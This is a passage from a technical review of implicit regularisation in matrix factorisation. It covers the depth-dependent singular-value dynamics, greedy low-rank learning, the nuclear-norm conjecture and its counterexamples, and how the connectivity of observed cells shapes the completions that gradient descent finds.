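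Suppose two singular values both start at 0.001, with a constant pull p of 1 on σ₁ and 0.5 on σ₂. At depth 1, both grow at a constant speed, so σ₂ is about 0.5 when σ₁ reaches 1. At depth 2, growth is exponential, with σ₁ = 0.001e^(2t) and σ₂ = 0.001e^t, so σ₂ is only 0.032 when σ₁ reaches 1. At depth 3, σ^(−1/3) falls at the constant rate p. For σ₁, it falls from 10 to 1 in 9 units of time. In that time, it falls from 10 to 5.5 for σ₂, which is then 1/5.5³, or about 0.006.

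| Depth L | σ₂ when σ₁ reaches 1, both starting at 10⁻³ | Time taken | σ₂ when σ₁ reaches 1, both starting at 10⁻⁶ | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 3.5 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 9.0 | 0.0000078 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 15 | 0.0000040 | 500 |

At depth 2, starting 1,000 times lower makes the leftover σ₂ about 32 times smaller. At depth 3, the same change makes it almost 800 times smaller, but training takes 11 times as long. Extra depth helps less and less, and even in the limit of infinite depth, σ₂ would still be 0.002 in the first case, twice its starting value.

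This result holds even if the pulls change, as long as their ratio stays fixed, because the pulls affect the relation between σ₂ and σ₁ only through that ratio. Arora and colleagues worked through one such case, where the only observation is a weighted sum of the table's entries. G is then the current error times the matrix of weights. Once the patterns in W line up with those of the weight matrix, all the pulls shrink in proportion as the error shrinks. At depth 3 or more, σ₂ stays below a ceiling however large σ₁ becomes, and in the depth-3 example that ceiling is 0.008. At depth 2 there is no ceiling, and σ₂ reaches 0.1 when σ₁ reaches 10.

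At depth 2 or more, a singular value that starts above zero can't reach zero in finite time under this equation, because its rate of change goes to zero as the value does. So the matrix keeps its full rank throughout training, and becomes low-rank only in the sense that most of its singular values are tiny.

### Training curves

Arora and colleagues tracked the ten largest singular values during training at depths 1, 2 and 3. The first data set was a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 with 2,000 observed entries. The second was 10,000 ratings drawn at random from MovieLens 100K, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 viewers. The standard deviation of the initial weights and the step size were both 0.001.

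On both data sets, the singular values of the factorised models hardly changed at first, then rose quickly after passing a certain size. The change from slow to fast was sharper at depth 3 than at depth 2. Training ended with a few large singular values and many small ones, and the gap between them was wider for the deeper model. At depth 1, how fast a singular value changes doesn't depend on its size, so there was no threshold.

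They also tested how well the patterns in W lined up with those of the gradient by computing u_rᵀGv_s for every pair of patterns r and s in the depth-2 model. The entries with r = s were much larger than the others for as long as the singular values were moving. This supports the worked example's assumption that each pattern grows under its own pull.

All the models had the same initial weight scale, so the deeper products started smaller. For 100-by-100 factors with weights of this size, the largest singular value of the product starts at roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴ at depth 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ at depth 3. Some of the sharper separation at depth 3 therefore comes from the smaller start rather than from the exponent. Nobody knows the true rank of the complete ratings table, so the MovieLens curves are evidence of a preference for low rank but not of accurate predictions.

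### Greedy low-rank learning

The singular-value equation also shows why training pauses. The rate Lσ_r^(2−2/L)p_r is zero if the pattern is absent (σ_r = 0) or the pull on it has vanished (p_r = 0). Suppose a matrix fits the data as well as any nearby matrix of the same rank. There is then no pull on the patterns it contains, and all other patterns are absent, so the matrix stops changing. If there is a positive pull on an absent pattern, adding that pattern would lower the loss. The matrix is then at a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

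Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, extended this to describe the whole training path. They studied symmetric matrices of the form W = UUᵀ. The general two-factor problem can be reduced to this form by stacking the two factors.

While W is close to zero, −G is the table of observations with zeros in the gaps. While this matrix stays fixed, the weights grow as in power iteration, which finds a matrix's strongest eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The strongest pattern outgrows the rest exponentially, so almost any small random start leads to the same rank-one matrix.

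The small ratings table from the first section has 4 and 2 in the top row, 2 in the lower left and one missing cell. With the missing cell set to zero, the table's eigenvalues are 4.83 and −0.83. In a symmetric factorisation, only the pattern with the positive eigenvalue can grow, and it starts in the direction (0.92, 0.38). As it grows, it turns towards (2, 1), which gives the entries 4, 2, 2 and 1. These match all three observations, so training stops with a prediction of 1 for the missing cell.

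If the fourth cell is also observed and contains a 3, no single pattern fits. The complete table has eigenvalues 5.56 and 1.44. Training at depth 2 first builds the stronger pattern, then stays near the best rank-one fit for a while. When both singular values start at 10⁻⁶, the stronger one reaches half its final size at t = 1.4 and the weaker one at t = 4.9. Between t = 2 and t = 3.5, the loss stays almost constant at about 1.0, so someone watching only the loss might think that training had finished.

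Li and colleagues described an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning, that carries out these stages explicitly. It starts from the zero matrix. In round r, it adds a tiny r-th column in the direction of the top eigenvector of −G, then runs gradient descent on all r columns until they stop changing. If −G still has a positive eigenvalue, it begins another round. If not, no new pattern can reduce the loss, and the algorithm returns its matrix. It therefore adds a rank only if it can't fit the data with the current one.

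The columns from earlier rounds keep changing after a new one is added. An older method, rank-one matrix pursuit, picks new patterns in the same way but afterwards adjusts only their strengths. This difference matters when entries are missing, because the best rank-one pattern for the observed cells usually isn't one of the patterns in the best rank-two fit.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the same path as the algorithm in the first round as the initialisation shrinks to zero, provided the top eigenvalue of −G at zero is positive and unique. They also proved that every point where training can stop is either a global minimum or a saddle point with a direction in which the loss decreases, and that gradient flow from a random start ends at such a saddle with probability zero. The proof for later rounds needs extra conditions, for example that the path arrives near each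 saddle with some component along that saddle's descent direction. They expect these conditions to hold in general but did not prove it.

Their experiments agree with the theory on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30% of its entries observed. At depth 2, they ran gradient descent from 20 random starts at each initial scale, and its path came closer to the algorithm's as the scale decreased. Gradient descent also passed close to the same four points: the zero matrix, the stopping points at ranks 1 and 2, and the true matrix. Whether the end of such a path minimises the rank or some norm is a separate question.

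### How small the start must be

If the factors start too large, the stages blur, because the second pattern has already grown by the time the first is complete. Let s be the initial size of the product's singular values, which is α^L if every factor starts as α times the identity matrix. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of −G at zero. At depth 2, the second pattern has grown to about s^(1−μ₂/μ₁) when the first is complete. Li and colleagues proved that at depth 3 or more, the error is at most a constant times s if every factor starts as a multiple of the identity and a rank-one matrix can fit the data.

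The difference is large when the two eigenvalues are close. In their 20-by-20 problem, μ₁ was 6.23 and μ₂ was 5.41, so the exponent 1 − μ₂/μ₁ is only 0.13. Suppose we want the second singular value to be at most 0.01 when the first reaches 1. With constant pulls in this ratio, the singular-value equation gives these starting sizes:

| Depth L | Starting size of the product, s | Initial weight scale, α |
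|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00000003 |
| 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 |

An initial weight of 0.03 is ordinary, but nobody trains networks from 0.00000003. These numbers are only rough, because the pulls in real training aren't constant, but experiments show the same pattern. When Li and colleagues reduced the initial scale, depth-2 models needed extremely small values to get close to the true matrix, whereas deeper ones succeeded at practical scales such as 10⁻³. When Arora and colleagues divided the initial standard deviation of 0.001 by 2 and by 4, the effective rank fell at depth 2 but didn't visibly change at depths 3 and 4. They suspected that depth 2 could eventually match the deeper models, but only with a much smaller initialisation than is customary.

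Deeper factorisations take longer to train. The wait before a pattern appears grows like ln(1/s) at depth 2 and like s^(−(1−2/L)) at greater depth, which gives the waiting times of 99 and 500 in the earlier table. To get through the long pauses, Li and colleagues lengthened the steps whenever the gradient was small. They scaled the steps for all weights by the same factor, so each step kept the direction of gradient descent, unlike steps in Adam. Adding layers beyond a moderate depth brings little further benefit. They proved that the paths converge as L goes to infinity if time is rescaled to match, and in a 20-by-20 experiment the models with 16 or more layers behaved almost identically.

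It is still an open question exactly how small random initial weights must be. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) notes that analysing the training path gives the most general results for matrix factorisation but doesn't determine the required variance of the initial weights. It studies the problem using an exact solution, in which each pattern grows on its own time scale and the stages are distinct only if these time scales are far enough apart.

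### Without balance

For two factors, gradient flow changes W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ at the same rate, so their difference stays constant throughout training, and factors that start balanced stay balanced. This difference is the matrix version of the quantity δ_i that Williams and colleagues found for ReLU units.

To see its effect, write one singular value as a product of two numbers, σ = w₂w₁, with w₂² − w₁² = δ. Its speed is then

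$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,p = \sqrt{\delta^2+4\sigma^2}\;p.$$

If δ = 0, this is the balanced equation at depth 2, and small singular values stall. If δ is large compared with σ, the speed is close to δp however small σ is, just as at depth 1. In the worked example, with δ = 1 for both singular values, σ₂ is 0.39 instead of 0.032 when σ₁ reaches 1. So a factorisation with one large factor and one small one loses most of its bias towards low rank, even if the product starts near zero. With small random weights in both factors, δ is about the size of the weights squared and soon becomes negligible.

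### Finite steps and noisy data

The equations so far describe infinitely small steps. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, analysed gradient descent with a finite step size h, with each factor starting as α times the identity. They assumed that every entry is observed, so their results concern the timing of the stages, not the filling of gaps. For two factors, they derived a range of steps during which the effective rank of W stays close to that of the best rank-r approximation of the target. This range exists for small enough α and h if the target's r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues differ. They define effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one, not through the entropy.

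In one of Wang and Chou's simulations, the target has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, with α = 0.01 and h = 0.005. The gradient flow solution predicts that the patterns reach half their final strength after about 115, 216 and 921 steps, and the simulation has visible plateaus at ranks 1, 2 and 3. With the error tolerances they chose, their guarantee covers the rank-2 plateau only from about step 584 to step 701 and doesn't cover the rank-1 plateau at all. Since the rank-1 plateau still appears in the simulation, the guarantee's conditions are stricter than necessary.

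Wang and Chou then added symmetric random noise E to the target without changing the factors or the training procedure. During the rank-r stage, the noise shifts the effective rank by at most 2r‖E‖/λ₁, apart from errors that are also present without noise, where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the target. For the rank-2 stage above with ‖E‖ = 0.1, the shift is at most 0.04, compared with an effective rank of 1.5.

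Given enough steps, however, gradient descent learns every positive eigenvalue of the noisy target, including those that come from noise. A noise pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 would reach half its strength after about 6,900 steps, compared with 921 for the weakest true pattern. Stopping between these points keeps the signal and leaves out most of the noise, as with label noise in ReLU networks.

When entries are missing, the evidence on step size is experimental. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, trained full-size depth-2 factorisations on 900 entries of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 3. After a million steps, the step size had no clear relation to how quickly the singular values of the result fell off, but a smaller initial scale made them fall off more steeply. Every result was only approximately low-rank, as the singular-value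 equation predicts.

Ordinary factorisation did much worse on a harder microscopy problem, reconstructing an image of blood cells from 185,600 measurements of light intensity. In matrix form, the correct answer has rank 1. Hou and colleagues used factors with 20 columns, initialised them randomly, scaled them to unit norm and trained for 10,000 steps. The singular values of the result decayed slowly, and the image was badly corrupted. The initial weights were far from the near-zero values that the theory assumes, which may explain why the preference for low rank was so weak.

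### Factors that grow without bound

Most of the theory also assumes that W stays bounded. Even the first-round result of Li and colleagues needs this assumption to conclude that gradient flow ends at the algorithm's rank-one answer. But for some tables, the loss keeps falling as an unobserved entry grows without bound. In an example by Razin and Cohen, which Hou and colleagues start from, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while its rank falls towards the minimum.

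Hou and colleagues compare this to the power method. Without rescaling, the vector in the power method also grows without limit, but its direction converges because its strongest component grows fastest. Similarly, a factorised matrix can approach low rank if one singular value keeps growing relative to the others, even though the matrix itself never converges.

They tested the idea with a modified factorisation, UDUᵀ, in which U has a bounded norm and a diagonal matrix D sets the overall size. On the 100-by-100 problem, this model returned a matrix of exactly rank 3 for every step size and initial scale they tried. A few columns of U grew first while the others shrank to zero, and further columns grew only after the loss had stopped improving. The staged growth therefore doesn't depend on unbounded factors. But the modified model is parameterised and trained differently, so its exact low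 rank doesn't carry over to ordinary factorisation.

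## Does gradient descent minimise a norm or the rank?

The small ratings table from the first section, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 2 and a gap below, has the same best completion by two criteria. Putting 1 in the gap gives the lowest rank, and it also gives the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If the 4 were a 1, the criteria would disagree:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

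A 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), with the last entry missing. Filling in 4 makes the second row twice the first, so the rank is 1 and the singular values are 5 and 0. Filling in 1 raises the rank to 2 but gives singular values 3 and 1, so the nuclear norm, which is their sum, falls from 5 to 4. Researchers have proposed both minimum rank and minimum nuclear norm as the rule for where gradient descent ends when a factorised matrix starts near zero.

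### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The nuclear norm came first. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied matrix sensing, where each observation is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries:

$$y_i = \langle A_i, X\rangle = \sum_{j,k} (A_i)_{jk}\,X_{jk}.$$

Matrix completion is the case where each weight matrix A_i picks out one cell of X. The factorisation X = UUᵀ, with a full-size U, makes X symmetric with no negative eigenvalues but doesn't restrict its rank.

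Suppose we run gradient flow to convergence from αX₀, where X₀ is a full-rank matrix, and repeat this as α shrinks toward zero. The conjecture is that if the results approach a limit that fits every observation, this limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all exact fits without negative eigenvalues.

The idea is a natural extension of linear regression. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal entries, so

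$$\|X\|_* = \mathrm{tr}(UU^{\top}) = \sum_{j,k} U_{jk}^2.$$

The fit with the smallest nuclear norm is therefore the one whose factor U is closest to zero, where training starts. In linear regression, gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to its starting point because it stays in a flat space that contains only one exact fit. Here the prediction is quadratic in U, so that proof doesn't apply.

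The evidence was mostly numerical. In one experiment, gradient descent adjusted 2,500 parameters to fit 300 random weighted sums of the entries of a hidden 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2. From a small start, it recovered the matrix well, and the result's nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible. With only 25 sums, recovery was impossible, but the nuclear norm was still low. Gunasekar and colleagues also systematically tested 3-by-3 symmetric tables with four observed values, using 15 patterns of observed cells and ten possible values per cell. After they discarded the tables without a valid completion, most of the rest ended near the smallest nuclear norm from small starts, and the largest deviation was within numerical error.

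Other results fitted the conjecture less well. On MovieLens 100K, the gradient descent solution had a nuclear norm of 8,876, while the smallest possible was 8,391. The gradient descent solution also had a lower error on held-out ratings, 0.263 compared with 0.288. Gunasekar and colleagues found discrepancies in some simulations too. They suggested that the starting weights weren't small enough, that the numerical approximation was at fault, or that the conjecture needed weakening.

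### The proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when the weight matrices commute, meaning that A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair, and training starts from a multiple of the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors of X never turn, and only its eigenvalues change. If s_i is the total correction from observation i during training, and a_ik is the eigenvalue of A_i for eigenvector k, then

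$$\lambda_k(X) = \alpha\,\exp\Big(2\sum_i s_i\,a_{ik}\Big).$$

In the equation x + 2y = 5 from the first section, let x and y be the diagonal entries of X, so that the single weight matrix has 1 and 2 on its diagonal. Then x = αe^(2s) and y = αe^(4s), so y = x²/α throughout training. For α = 0.0001, the factorised version satisfies the equation at x = 0.016 and y = 2.492. As α shrinks, its answer approaches (0, 2.5), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum, whereas plain gradient descent on x and y ended at (1, 2).

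No solution with x ≥ 0 has a sum below 2.5, because x + y is then at least half of x + 2y, and half of x + 2y is always 2.5. The general proof likewise multiplies each observation by a suitable number, ½ in this example, and adds the results to get a lower bound on the nuclear norm of every exact fit. The corrections s_i, divided by ½ ln(1/α), converge to these multipliers, and the nuclear norm of the limit of training equals the bound.

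In matrix completion, the weight matrices of two cells in the same row or column do not commute. The theorem therefore applies only to tables with at most one observed cell in each row and column, and such tables provide little information about their missing cells.

### The proof for many random measurements

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved the conjecture in a different case. Their condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires that the m measurements nearly preserve the size of every matrix of low rank:

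$$\Big|\,\frac{y_1^2+\dots+y_m^2}{m}-\|X\|_F^2\,\Big| \;\le\; \delta\,\|X\|_F^2.$$

Here y_i is again the i-th observation of X, ‖X‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries, and δ is a small number. For low-rank matrices, the training loss is then almost proportional to the true squared error over all entries. Li, Ma and Zhang showed that the trained matrix stays close to low rank for a long time. During that time, gradient descent behaves nearly as it would if the whole matrix were observed.

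Suppose the true d-by-d matrix has rank r, no negative eigenvalues and a largest eigenvalue of 1, and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 1/κ. If the property holds with small enough δ for matrices of rank up to 4r, then during a long window of training steps

$$\|UU^{\top}-X^{*}\|_F^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\kappa^2},$$

with a constant C. A smaller starting scale α gives a smaller error and a longer window. The result covers finite steps, and about dr² measurements with random Gaussian weights are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The factorisation is essential. Li, Ma and Zhang point out that gradient descent on X itself, from the same measurements, converges to a fit that doesn't generalise.

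Under this theorem's conditions, the true matrix has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm among the exact fits, so we can't tell from it which of the two gradient descent minimises. The theorem also doesn't cover matrix completion. A matrix with a 1 in a single unobserved cell and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, but all its observed entries are zero, so the condition fails for any δ below 1.

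### What depth does to the conjecture

If gradient descent on a product of two matrices minimises the nuclear norm, then on a product of three or more it might minimise something closer to the rank. The Schatten quasi-norms are candidates. They replace the sum of the singular values with the sum of their p-th powers, for some p between 0 and 1. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the rank.

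Arora and colleagues extended the commuting proof to every depth, again with each factor starting as a multiple of the identity. As the starting product shrinks to zero, the solution still approaches the one with the smallest nuclear norm. In the x + 2y = 5 example, three factors also lead to (0, 2.5). From a starting product of 0.0001, x ends at 0.0007 with three factors and 0.016 with two, so depth changes how fast the answer approaches the limit but not the limit itself.

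They also constructed commuting problems that rule out the Schatten quasi-norms. In these, training ends at a matrix with two 1s on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Adding the same number ε to the two cells that link the 1s doesn't affect the observations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

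The singular values change from 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum remains 2, but for any p below 1 the sum of their p-th powers falls. At ε = 1 the rank falls to 1, so an exact fit of rank 1 exists, although training converges to a fit of rank 2.

On ordinary matrix completion, however, depth made a difference. Arora and colleagues compared factorisations with the smallest-nuclear-norm solution on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, varying the number of randomly observed entries. All the methods converged to the true matrix when many entries were observed. With few entries, both shallow and deep factorisations produced fits with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the smallest-nuclear-norm solution, and the difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. Reducing the step size made no noticeable difference.

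Arora and colleagues suspected that the gaps Gunasekar and colleagues had seen had the same cause, and that a plot of effective rank would have shown it. They conjectured that no single norm or quasi-norm captures gradient descent's preference at any depth. At that point, they had experiments but no proven example of gradient descent departing from the smallest-norm solution.

### A missing entry that grows without limit

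Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, supplied one with a 2-by-2 table. Three entries are observed and one, x, is missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every x, so every exact completion has rank 2. The product of the singular values is 1, and their squares add up to x² + 2, which gives

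$$\sigma_{1,2} = \frac{\sqrt{x^2+4}\,\pm\,|x|}{2}.$$

| Missing entry x | σ₁ | σ₂ | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 | 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm and all other Schatten norms and quasi-norms are smallest at x = 0. Minimising any other norm also keeps x within a bounded range, because a norm grows without limit when any entry does. The effective rank falls towards 1 only as x goes to plus or minus infinity, so minimising it conflicts with minimising any norm.

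Training decides between them through the sign of the determinant. As the singular-value equation shows, at depth 2 or more a singular value can't reach zero in finite time from a balanced start. The determinant therefore never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive, and call the current loss ℓ, half the sum of the squared errors. No error can be larger than √(2ℓ). The two entries that should be 1 are then at least 1 − √(2ℓ), and the entry that should be 0 is at most √(2ℓ) in absolute value. Since the determinant is positive, the product of the diagonal entries has to exceed the product of the other two, so once √(2ℓ) is below 1,

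$$|x| \;>\; \frac{\big(1-\sqrt{2\ell}\big)^2}{\sqrt{2\ell}}.$$

At a loss of 0.0001, |x| is larger than 68, and at a loss of 0.000001 it is larger than 700. An exact fit would need a determinant of −1, which this run can't reach in finite time. Its loss can approach zero only if |x| goes to infinity, which sends every norm of W to infinity while the effective rank falls to 1.

This happens with probability at least one half. Flipping the signs in one row of one factor reverses the sign of the determinant but doesn't change the distribution of common random starting weights, so half of all starts have a positive determinant. Shrinking the weights doesn't change the sign, so starting with smaller weights doesn't prevent this. The theorem doesn't cover starts with a negative determinant.

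The argument shows what happens to x if the loss goes to zero, but not that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved separately that it does, but only for depth 2 and a start at a multiple of the identity. In their experiments at several depths, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, including when training started from ordinary unbalanced random weights. The runs followed a common curve at first. After they left it, the missing entry grew more slowly relative to the fall in the loss. Runs with smaller steps, smaller starting weights or greater depth left the curve later.

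The zero in the table might look like a special case, so Razin and Cohen also varied the observed values. If the observed 0 is a small positive number ε instead, the smallest-nuclear-norm completion has x = ε, and the only rank-1 completion has x = 1/ε:

| Observed ε | x for the smallest nuclear norm | Its nuclear norm | x for rank 1 | Its nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
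| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 100.01 |

If a run has a positive determinant and fits all three values, then εx − 1 ≥ 0, so x ≥ 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, training would fill the missing entry with at least 100, even though the observed entries are 1, 1 and 0.01. The divergence is thus the extreme case of a conflict that also exists for ordinary tables and weakens gradually as ε grows.

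The diverging example doesn't contradict the original conjecture, which assumes that training approaches a finite limit. Li, Luo and Lyu, whose greedy low-rank learning the previous section described, gave a counterexample that meets this condition. In their 4-by-4 symmetric table, the observed cells are (1,3) with value 1, (1,4) and (2,3) with value R, and their mirror images. For R = 100, the smallest-nuclear-norm completion has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. The matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100) also fits all the observations. It has rank 1 but a nuclear norm of 20,002, and it fills some of the empty cells with 10,000. Li, Luo and Lyu proved that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start converges to this second matrix. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly lists the universal nuclear-norm conjecture as false.

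### Which observed cells share a row or column

In some of the examples so far, gradient descent provably minimises the nuclear norm, and in others it provably does not. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) explained much of the difference by the positions of the observed cells. Two observed cells are linked if they lie in the same row or column. The table is connected if chains of links join all the observed cells. Otherwise the observed cells fall into separate groups.

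Their three example tables differ by one observation each:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&?\\3&?&?\\?&?&5\end{pmatrix},\quad
M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&?\\3&4&?\\?&?&5\end{pmatrix},\quad
M_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&?\\3&4&?\\6&?&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

In M₁ and M₂, the 5 shares no row or column with another observed cell. In M₃, the 6 links it to the rest. Bai and colleagues trained full-size two-factor models on each table from very small random weights:

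| Table | Observed cells | Lowest possible rank | Rank reached | Smallest nuclear norm reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | Two groups, one incomplete | 1 | 2 | No |
| M₂ | Two groups, both complete | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| M₃ | One connected group | 2 | 2 | No |

The result for separate groups holds because an observation in row i and column j updates only row i of the first factor and column j of the second. Two groups with no row or column in common therefore share no parameters, and training solves two independent problems.

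In M₁, the top-left group contains 1, 2, 3 and a gap. It is connected, so training fills the gap with 6, which gives a single pattern of strength √50, or about 7.07. The 5 adds a second pattern, bringing the nuclear norm to about 12.07. Putting 1 in the gap instead would reduce the nuclear norm to 10. The rank could also be 1, but only if the two groups used the same pattern, and no observation links them.

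In M₂, the top-left group has no gaps, so the observed entries fix every value within both groups. The nuclear norms of the groups add up to 5.83 + 5 = 10.83, and no completion of the whole table has a smaller nuclear norm. A rank-2 completion exists, for example one in which the third column copies the first, but training doesn't find it. The values in the cells between the groups depend on the random starting weights.

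M₃ has infinitely many completions of rank 2. In one family, the third row, (6, 8, 5), is twice the second, so the entry above the 5 is 2.5 and the top-right entry can take any value. Bai and colleagues found that training reaches one particular rank-2 completion, which isn't the one with the smallest nuclear norm. So even when training reaches the lowest rank, the rank alone doesn't determine the missing entries.

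They proved only part of this. They showed that if the observations form separate groups that are all fully observed, the limit from a vanishing start has the smallest nuclear norm, provided the limit exists and fits the data. This covers M₂, although its observations don't commute. The evidence that connected tables lead to the lowest rank comes from experiments on all the sampling patterns of a 3-by-3 table, random 4-by-4 matrices of rank 1 to 3, and 10-by-10 matrices of rank 1. Their theorem about the lowest rank assumes that training reaches the best matrix of each rank before moving on to the next, which is most of what needs proving. They leave to future work why connected observations should lead to the lowest rank.

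Their set-up also assumes that the observed values are nonzero. Razin and Cohen's 2-by-2 table is connected but contains a zero, and all its exact completions have rank 2, so the connectivity rule doesn't predict the missing value.

The separate groups also show a limit of greedy low-rank learning. For a table with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners and 5 in the centre, the algorithm and the trained factorisation both begin by fitting the corners. The algorithm then puts zeros in the other cells, but gradient descent fills them with values that vary with the random start. Bai and colleagues traced the difference to a condition in the theory of Li, Luo and Lyu, which requires the first stopping point to be a local optimum among rank-1 matrices. Here it isn't, because a rank-1 matrix that also fits the 5 has a lower loss, and training cannot move towards it.

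### A third factor connects separate groups

With three factors, every prediction uses the middle one, so groups that share no row or column still share parameters. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, identify this coupling as a main reason why depth strengthens the preference for low rank. For tables observed only on the diagonal, they proved that training at depth 3 or more is coupled unless the weights start diagonal. They also proved, for a family of starting weights, that the matrix converges to rank 1 if and only if training is coupled.

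This reconciles Arora and colleagues' theorem with their experiments. The theorem starts every factor at a multiple of the identity. From that start, fitting a table with two observed 1s on the diagonal leaves its other cells at zero at any depth, so the result has rank 2. Random weights aren't diagonal, so deep factorisations in experiments avoid this outcome. Bai and colleagues' connectivity result is therefore mainly about two-factor factorisations, the depth their proofs cover.

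Coupling also matters when data arrives in stages. According to Shin and Yun, depth-2 networks that first train on separate groups of observations don't reach low rank when training resumes with additional data that connects the groups. By then the network has already learned a pattern for each group, and its weights are no longer near zero. Deeper networks avoid this problem because they are already biased towards low rank in the first phase.

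### Is rank minimisation a general rule?

Razin and Cohen suggested that rank minimisation may be a more useful description than minimising any norm. It fits much of the evidence better, but it does not always hold. In the commuting example of Arora and colleagues, training ends at rank 2 although a rank-1 fit exists, and two-factor models do the same on M₁. Greedy learning can also settle on a poor fit at some rank and add another pattern too early, even when a better fit of the same rank exists.

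Computational complexity gives a more general reason to doubt that gradient descent minimises the rank. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) notes that finding the lowest-rank matrix that matches a given set of entries is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every table. If gradient descent always found that matrix, training would have to take extremely long for some tables. The theorems allow for this because they let the starting weights shrink to zero, which makes training take ever longer. In practical training, gradient descent can at most find the lowest rank often. Razin and Cohen themselves describe the dynamics as a local search for low rank.

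The preference for low rank over small norm extends beyond matrices. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) proves a bias towards low rank for factorised tensors (tables with more than two dimensions) and for the non-linear networks equivalent to them, though each type of network needs its own definition of rank. In classification, the counterpart of a small norm is a large margin, which is how far the correct class's score exceeds the others, relative to the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports that deep models with ten classes often settled on low-rank solutions even though another solution had a clearly larger margin. With 16 classes, the effective rank after long training fell steadily as depth increased.

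Other researchers have looked for a quantity that is neither a norm nor the rank. In *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022) measure distances between matrices with a geometry defined by the factorisation. Some regions of the space of matrices have much more volume than others in this geometry, and they propose that training from small weights is biased towards the high-volume regions. This would explain low rank as a consequence of volume, but it remains a proposal supported by calculations and numerical experiments. A recent overview, *Compressive Sensing* (2026), still describes the low-rank limit for general matrix recovery as expected by analogy with simpler vector problems.

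## Are smoothness and low rank the same preference?

A greyscale image is both a function of position and a matrix of brightness values, so either a coordinate network or a factorisation can fill in its missing pixels. The network favours images made of low frequencies, while the factorisation favours images of low rank, and some images meet only one of these descriptions.

### Patterns that are simple in only one way

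Let x be the horizontal position and y the vertical position. The pattern sin(25x) sin(25y) oscillates quickly in both directions, but every row is a multiple of sin(25x), so its rank is 1. The much smoother pattern cos(x − y) has rank 2, because

$$\cos(x-y) = \cos x\,\cos y + \sin x\,\sin y,$$

and each product on the right is one column of scores times one row of scores. By the same identity, cos(25(x − y)) also has rank 2. The rank of a wave therefore does not depend on how fast it oscillates.

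The rank of an image of a line depends on the line's direction. In a black n × n image, a white horizontal line one pixel thick gives a matrix of rank 1. A line along the main diagonal gives the identity matrix, which has n equal singular values and so has rank n. But rotating a line rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, so the balance of high and low frequencies stays roughly the same.

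Shuffling the rows of a table leaves every singular value unchanged but turns a smooth gradient into irregular stripes. In a factorisation, each row of the table has its own row of weights in the last factor, so shuffling both in the same way reproduces the same training run. Since the starting weights are independent random numbers, row order makes no systematic difference to the result. A coordinate network, however, takes the row's position as an input. After shuffling, neighbouring positions have unrelated brightness, so the network's predictions between them become useless.

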